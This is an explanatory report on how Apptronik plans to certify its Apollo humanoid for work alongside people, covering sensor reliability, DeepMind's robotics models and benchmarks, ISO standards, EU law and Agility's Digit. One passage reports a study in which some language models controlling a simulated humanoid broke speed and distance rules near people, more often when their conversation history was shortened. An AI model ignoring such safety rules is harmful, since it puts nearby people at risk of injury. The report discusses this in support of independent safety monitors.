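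Engineers can estimate a light curtain's rate of dangerous failures from the failure rates of its parts and the share of faults its self-checks catch. A learned vision model is harder to assess because it can miss a person even when every part is working, perhaps because of glare or an unusual posture. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a detector fails less than once per million hours, a company would need about three million hours without a failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take roughly four months to log those hours, and a major update to the model could make much of that evidence obsolete.

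Even 99% accuracy may fall far short. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that at that rate, a robot making 10,000 movements a day would still make 100 mistakes a day.

One solution is to trigger the stop with a simpler detector, such as a safety-rated laser scanner, which does not need to recognize a person because it reacts to anything in its field. But most of these scanners scan only a flat plane, which would tilt as a biped walked and could miss an arm reaching over a table. Sensors on the robot's body could cover some blind spots. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, is building a humanoid with a skin that detects both touch and nearby objects, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

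Cardenas could mean any of these approaches, or a combination. Customers will know what the phrase means when Apptronik publishes a performance level and the conditions in which it holds.

### AI reasoning and Google DeepMind's tests

Apptronik also says that "advanced AI reasoning can support more context-aware decisions" about safety. For example, an AI model might detect that Apollo is about to hand someone a knife blade first, which a fixed zone can't do because it only stops the robot when something comes within a set distance.

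Google DeepMind develops the models. Cardenas described the company to Koetsier as both an investor and a collaborator. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a model that controls all of Apollo 2's body. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks and can stop the robot if someone comes too close. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume work only once the area was clear. They also report that it outperformed its predecessor and other leading models in tests of detecting people and following safety instructions.

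Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark covers similar decisions. According to DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether an AI agent refuses tasks that break operating rules, orders protective stops when people are too close or hardware fails, and asks for help when unsure. A correct stop can prevent a collision, but the benchmark does not measure how hard Apollo would hit someone if the agent ordered the stop late.

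Speed is a particular concern. In a separate test of finding key moments in videos, ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average. Someone walking at 1.6 meters per second covers about 1.5 meters in that time, more than the distance in the earlier example, although the test did not measure how quickly ER 2 reacts to a person.

Google DeepMind does not present the models as a substitute for conventional protection. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, it says that its feature for stopping when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system." In its model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device, Google DeepMind (2026) reports tracking collision rates for some robots. But it tested that model mainly on two-armed tasks at a fixed spot and put the risks of moving around and whole-body control outside the model's scope. It recommends separate controllers for balance and force, along with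 hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

An experiment with smaller and older language models supports that division of labor. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave four models simple rules for a humanoid, such as moving at no more than 30% speed when a person was within 1 meter and stopping when a person was within 0.5 meters. The models responded to typed commands and made-up sensor readings in 40 sessions of 100 turns each. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, while GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session. When the researchers shortened the conversation history to save computing power, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 3.8 violations to 7.2.

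Newer models may do much better, but a fixed rule can easily enforce a distance limit, and Bajrami and colleagues recommend using one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a proposal by Grid Robotics, likewise puts a fast monitor outside the reasoning model, where it can slow or stop the robot without waiting for the model to decide.

For Apollo, this would mean the AI could add caution but not override the impact zone. The two would also need separate sensors to be fully independent, because if they shared a camera, neither would detect a person hidden from it.

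## How Cardenas plans to move from separated work areas to certified shared ones

Cardenas most fully explained how Apollo should come to share space with people in his October 2025 interview with Heater. Customers would first find out whether the robot is useful, then certify its safety. Apptronik would start in factories and warehouses, where barriers can keep people away, and leave homes until last. The plan depends on safety standards that committees were still writing in 2026.

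### Pilots before certification

Cardenas divides a pilot into two stages. Apptronik first brings robots to a customer's site and checks whether they can do the job well enough to be worth using. The companies turn to integration, security, safety and certification only after that. Apptronik's work with GXO began earlier than this, with what GXO (2024) called an "early-stage proof-of-concept program." The companies tested Apollo in a lab before taking it to a US distribution center, according to The Engineer's *GXO Logistics begins trials of Apptronik's Apollo humanoid robot*.

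This order saves effort because a safety assessment applies to a particular task. If Apptronik certified Apollo for loading a conveyor and the customer then found the robot too slow, most of the certification work would be wasted. But employees are also on site during the early tests, so the customer has to protect them another way, usually by keeping them out of the robot's area.

Apptronik can postpone certifying Apollo, but safety hardware is harder to add later. Agility Robotics learned this with its humanoid, Digit, whose only functional-safety feature by the third generation was a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if communication failed. It later built a safety controller into Digit that could bring the robot to a controlled stop before cutting the power. Apptronik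 can avoid a similar redesign only if the Apollos in its pilots already have the stopping and sensing hardware that certification will require.

The robots in Apptronik's pilot with Mercedes-Benz all had legs, according to Heater's interview. NASA wrote in January 2026 that Apollos were helping people in factories build Mercedes-Benz cars. This help could mean handing parts to a worker or filling boxes behind a fence. Cardenas did not tell Heater how the carmaker kept the robots apart from its staff.

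### From factories to homes

Cardenas expects humanoids to spread first to logistics and manufacturing, then to healthcare, hospitality and retail, and finally to homes and assistive care. He told Heater that tens of thousands of Apptronik's robots could be at work within five years, and that by then they would be starting to enter commercial markets beyond industry.

In the industrial phase, Cardenas said, "you can solve a lot of the safety cases by separating the robots" from people. Meanwhile, the industry would work toward "collaborative or cooperative safety standards." Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, distinguished the two terms in a talk that Tech Briefs (2025) reported. A cooperatively safe robot can be in the same place as a person but does not handle the same object, whereas a collaborative one can. So a robot needs cooperative safety to walk past a worker and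 collaborative safety to hand that worker a box.

Cardenas is starting in industry mainly because failures there do less harm. If Apollo drops a box in a factory, he said, "that's not great, but that's not catastrophic." That is true if the box lands on an empty floor, but a 55-pound box could break the foot of someone standing beside the robot, so his argument is weaker once the barriers are removed.

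Cardenas said that even "99.99% safe" would be tough commercially once many robots were living in homes with toddlers and grandparents. He did not say what the percentage measured. If it means that 99.99% of a robot's close encounters with a child go safely, and each robot has 50 of these encounters a day, one home would have a failure about every 200 days, and 10,000 homes would have 50 failures a day in total. Most might be harmless bumps, but few companies could survive if even a small share caused serious injuries.

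Homes are also less predictable. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies training data for AI, cited children, pets, clutter and changing light in an interview for *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026). Cass argued that a robot maker earns trust by showing that it learns from every unexpected failure. iMerit would profit from that work, but the point is reasonable, and it supports starting where failures do little harm.

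Cardenas thinks that what Apptronik learns in industry will help bring robots into the home. That should be true for reliable joints, batteries and stopping systems. However, toddlers are not allowed in warehouses, so even a million safe hours there would not show how Apollo should respond to a child who grabs its leg.

Cardenas admitted to Heater that such questions were still open. He praised 1X, a rival that is going straight to the home, for a "bold choice" and for innovations that he said had advanced thinking about safety there, though he did not name them. His praise is slightly at odds with his own plan, since he considers 1X's route premature.

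### The comparison with cars

Heater asked how far it would set the industry back when a robot eventually hurt someone. Cardenas replied that cars kill people all the time but their benefits outweigh the harm, and that robots would be similar. He expected some acceptance of accidents if robots delivered enough value. He also said that people hold robots to a much higher standard than they hold humans, and that "move fast and break things" was the wrong approach around infants.

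This is mainly a prediction about what society will tolerate, and it may well be right. Whether people ought to tolerate the accidents depends on who bears the risk and who agreed to it. Even cars are an imperfect example of consent, because drivers accept some danger in return for getting somewhere, while pedestrians benefit less and never agreed to the risk.

In a warehouse, the employer decides to buy the robot and gets most of the savings, while the worker stands next to it. The worker may also lift fewer heavy boxes, but someone who needs the job cannot easily refuse to work beside the robot. Real consent would at least require telling workers what the robot can do to them and letting them report problems without penalty.

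A parent might buy a home robot to fold laundry, and a toddler would share the risk without having any say. Cardenas's argument is much stronger for his long-standing dream of assistive care. An elderly person who chooses a robot to stay out of a nursing home both takes the risk and gets the benefit, and might sensibly accept a danger that would be unacceptable for a child.

The comparison also leaves out how societies manage the danger of cars, through driving licenses, compulsory insurance, crash tests and decades of accident statistics. Humanoids have no comparable accident record yet, so nobody can weigh their benefits against a known injury rate.

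### Building on the rules for mobile robots

In 2023 Cardenas told Demaitre that safety standards for AMRs and for mobile manipulation (arms on moving bases) were "well-worn paths." Apptronik could build on these. He expected standards unique to humanoids to follow, such as those proposed by a committee on legged robots at the standards organization ASTM International.

Wise was less optimistic at the Automate trade show in May 2025. "There are zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots," she said, and existing standards did not cover humanoids. She argued that the methods that keep AMRs safe do not suit a robot that has to balance and touch things. A study group at the IEEE, an engineers' association, also argued in 2025 that humanoids needed their own standards.

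The two positions differ less than they appear to. Apptronik can reuse methods such as monitoring a person's distance or calculating how often a part will fail. But ISO, the international standards body, distinguishes robots that stay upright without power from those that do not. In its proposal for ISO 25785-1, it said that the existing standards for factory robots, driverless trucks and service robots did not cover self-balancing industrial robots. A separate ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots also excludes them.

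The line depends on balance and not on human shape, so Apollo falls on both sides of it:

| Rules | Status in 2026 | Coverage | Relevance to Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Published in 2025 | Industrial robots and their applications, except hazards from moving around | Arms and industrial tasks |
| ISO 26058-1 | Draft | Industrial mobile robots that do not need power to balance | Probably Apollo on a stable wheeled base |
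| ISO 25785-1 | Draft | Industrial mobile robots that need power to balance | Apollo on legs |
| ISO 13482 | Revision in preparation | Service robots outside industry and medicine | Shops, hotels and homes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply in January 2027 | Machinery sold in the EU | Any version sold there |

Cardenas's 2023 approach therefore works much better for Apollo on wheels. This gives Apptronik a regulatory reason to start with wheels, in addition to the lower risk of falls.

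### What the rules require

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d for safety functions in general, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The new edition is more flexible. It gives each function a default level, such as c for an emergency stop and d for the protective stop that a sensor triggers, and designers can choose a different level if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. It also includes the contact-force limits of ISO/TS 15066.

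On September 7, 2026, the EU formally recognized ISO 10218 under its Machinery Directive. Regulators will now presume that a manufacturer who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This only partly helps Apptronik, because ISO (2025) excludes hazards from the movement of robots on mobile platforms. It also excludes healthcare, household products and places open to the public, so it doesn't cover most of the markets Cardenas plans to enter later.

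ISO describes 25785-1 as a standard for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, with more comments and voting ahead. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026. The draft does not cover robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so it would not apply to Apollo while a person steered it remotely to collect data. A second part, on integrating these robots into workplaces, is to follow.

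The Machinery Regulation is law, whereas ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The regulation replaces the Machinery Directive and adds requirements for autonomous mobile machines and protection against tampering. It also requires an independent assessment of safety systems that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour." This requirement is clearly relevant to a vision model that keeps learning after delivery, but less clearly to one that Apptronik trains and then freezes.

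### What certification proves

A company can certify a part, a whole robot or a robot's use in a particular workplace. Apptronik has so far provided evidence mostly about parts. Apollo uses Texas Instruments technology that the German testing company TÜV SÜD has certified for functional safety, according to Texas Instruments' *Building innovative humanoids for the future*. Texas Instruments also provides estimates of how often and in what ways its parts fail, and how well diagnostics catch the faults.

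These estimates matter because failures add up. Suppose a stop depends on 30 motor-control chips, and each fails dangerously 100 times per billion hours. If any one of these failures could prevent the stop, the robot would have three dangerous failures per million hours, too many for performance level d. If self-checks caught 90% of them in time, the rate would fall to 0.3 per million hours, low enough for level d if only the chips are counted. These figures are illustrative. Apptronik's engineers need real ones to do the same calculation.

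Texas Instruments says its parts help prepare for later certification of the whole system. A certificate for the robot would have to cover everything involved in a safety function, from the sensor that detects a person to the software that keeps Apollo upright while it stops. Even such a certificate would not establish whether a given workplace is safe. ANSI, the US standards body, notes that ISO 10218-1 does not address a robot as a complete machine, because the gripper, the load and the surroundings also matter.

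Assessing the workplace application brings all of these together. It would show, for example, whether a worker can safely stand beside Apollo while it lowers boxes onto a particular shelf. But each new task may need a new assessment, which is a problem for a robot sold on its versatility. Apptronik could reduce the number of assessments by certifying a family of tasks with the same limits on speed, weight and tools, though customers would lose some of the freedom they are paying for.

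### How far Agility has got

A robot can have certified-grade parts and still need much more work before it can safely share space with people. The onboard safety controller in Agility's Digit has functions that meet performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility still judged these functions insufficient to protect people nearby, and as of mid-2026 it had put every Digit it deployed in a workcell.

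Workcells take up a lot of room. "You cannot put 150 robots into a warehouse" if each needs a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls, Agility's Daniel Diez said in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If Diez meant feet, 150 cells would cover 30,000 square feet, not counting the aisles between them.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without barriers. Tangermann reported that when it detects a person, it can stop, move out of the way, or lower itself so that it has less far to fall. It also uses lights and sounds to warn people that it is about to move. Claims Journal still described legged humanoids as less predictable than wheeled ones and a bigger safety risk.

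Before Agility released its new robot, one of its representatives said of cooperative safety that "we have solved it" in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*. Independent evidence for this is limited. Gend's *Meet your robotic coworker* mentions that Agility reported passing a field safety inspection at a live site, but Digit's working sites had barriers. Claims Journal's account of the Digit 5 launch mentions no independent certificate for working without barriers.

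Agility does have help in getting certified. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* that Agility was the first company to use Nvidia's Halos safety system for robots, and that Nvidia runs a lab that helps partners prepare for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

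GXO, which also uses Digit, plans to start at two more US sites in early 2027 with Digit 4 and switch to Digit 5 later, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). Cardenas proposes much the same sequence, in which the robot first does useful work behind barriers and then moves into shared space when it is ready.

### The GXO agreement

Cardenas's plan will get its largest test so far under GXO's agreement with Apptronik, announced in November 2026. Robotics & Automation News reports that the companies will expand trials of Apollo in working warehouses from 2027, covering picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes. The trials are meant to validate the safety, security and technical requirements for larger deployments. The companies will assess each use separately against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations.

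If Apollo meets the targets, the first deployment will follow in North America in late 2027, and GXO could take up to 1,000 robots over four years. The agreement is a letter of intent, according to the Taiwanese news report *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (商傳媒, 2026). GXO would rent the robots as a service, and its chief executive has acknowledged that humanoids have not yet produced a full return on investment, according to *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids* (Koetsier, 2026).

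Apollo has reached 96% of the human rate in warehouse tests such as kitting (gathering the parts for a job), 商傳媒 reports. For that task, at least, Apptronik seems close to finishing the stage of a pilot that tests whether the robot is useful. It would then use the 2027 trials to work on safety, which comes second in Cardenas's plan.

They will have less than a year to do it before the planned deployment. If ISO 25785-1 is not ready by then, Apptronik and GXO could agree on their own requirements for legged robots, start with wheeled ones, or keep people behind barriers. The EU Machinery Regulation will not determine the requirements for sites in North America. The announcement mentions trials alongside GXO's staff but does not specify how close the staff will work to the robots.

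The safety and productivity targets may also conflict. Suppose Apollo works at 96% of the human rate but pauses for 10 seconds every two minutes because someone walks past. Losing about 8% of its working time would lower its output to 88% of the human rate. GXO could recover the lost time by rerouting people around the robot, but that would bring back some of the separation Cardenas hopes to end.
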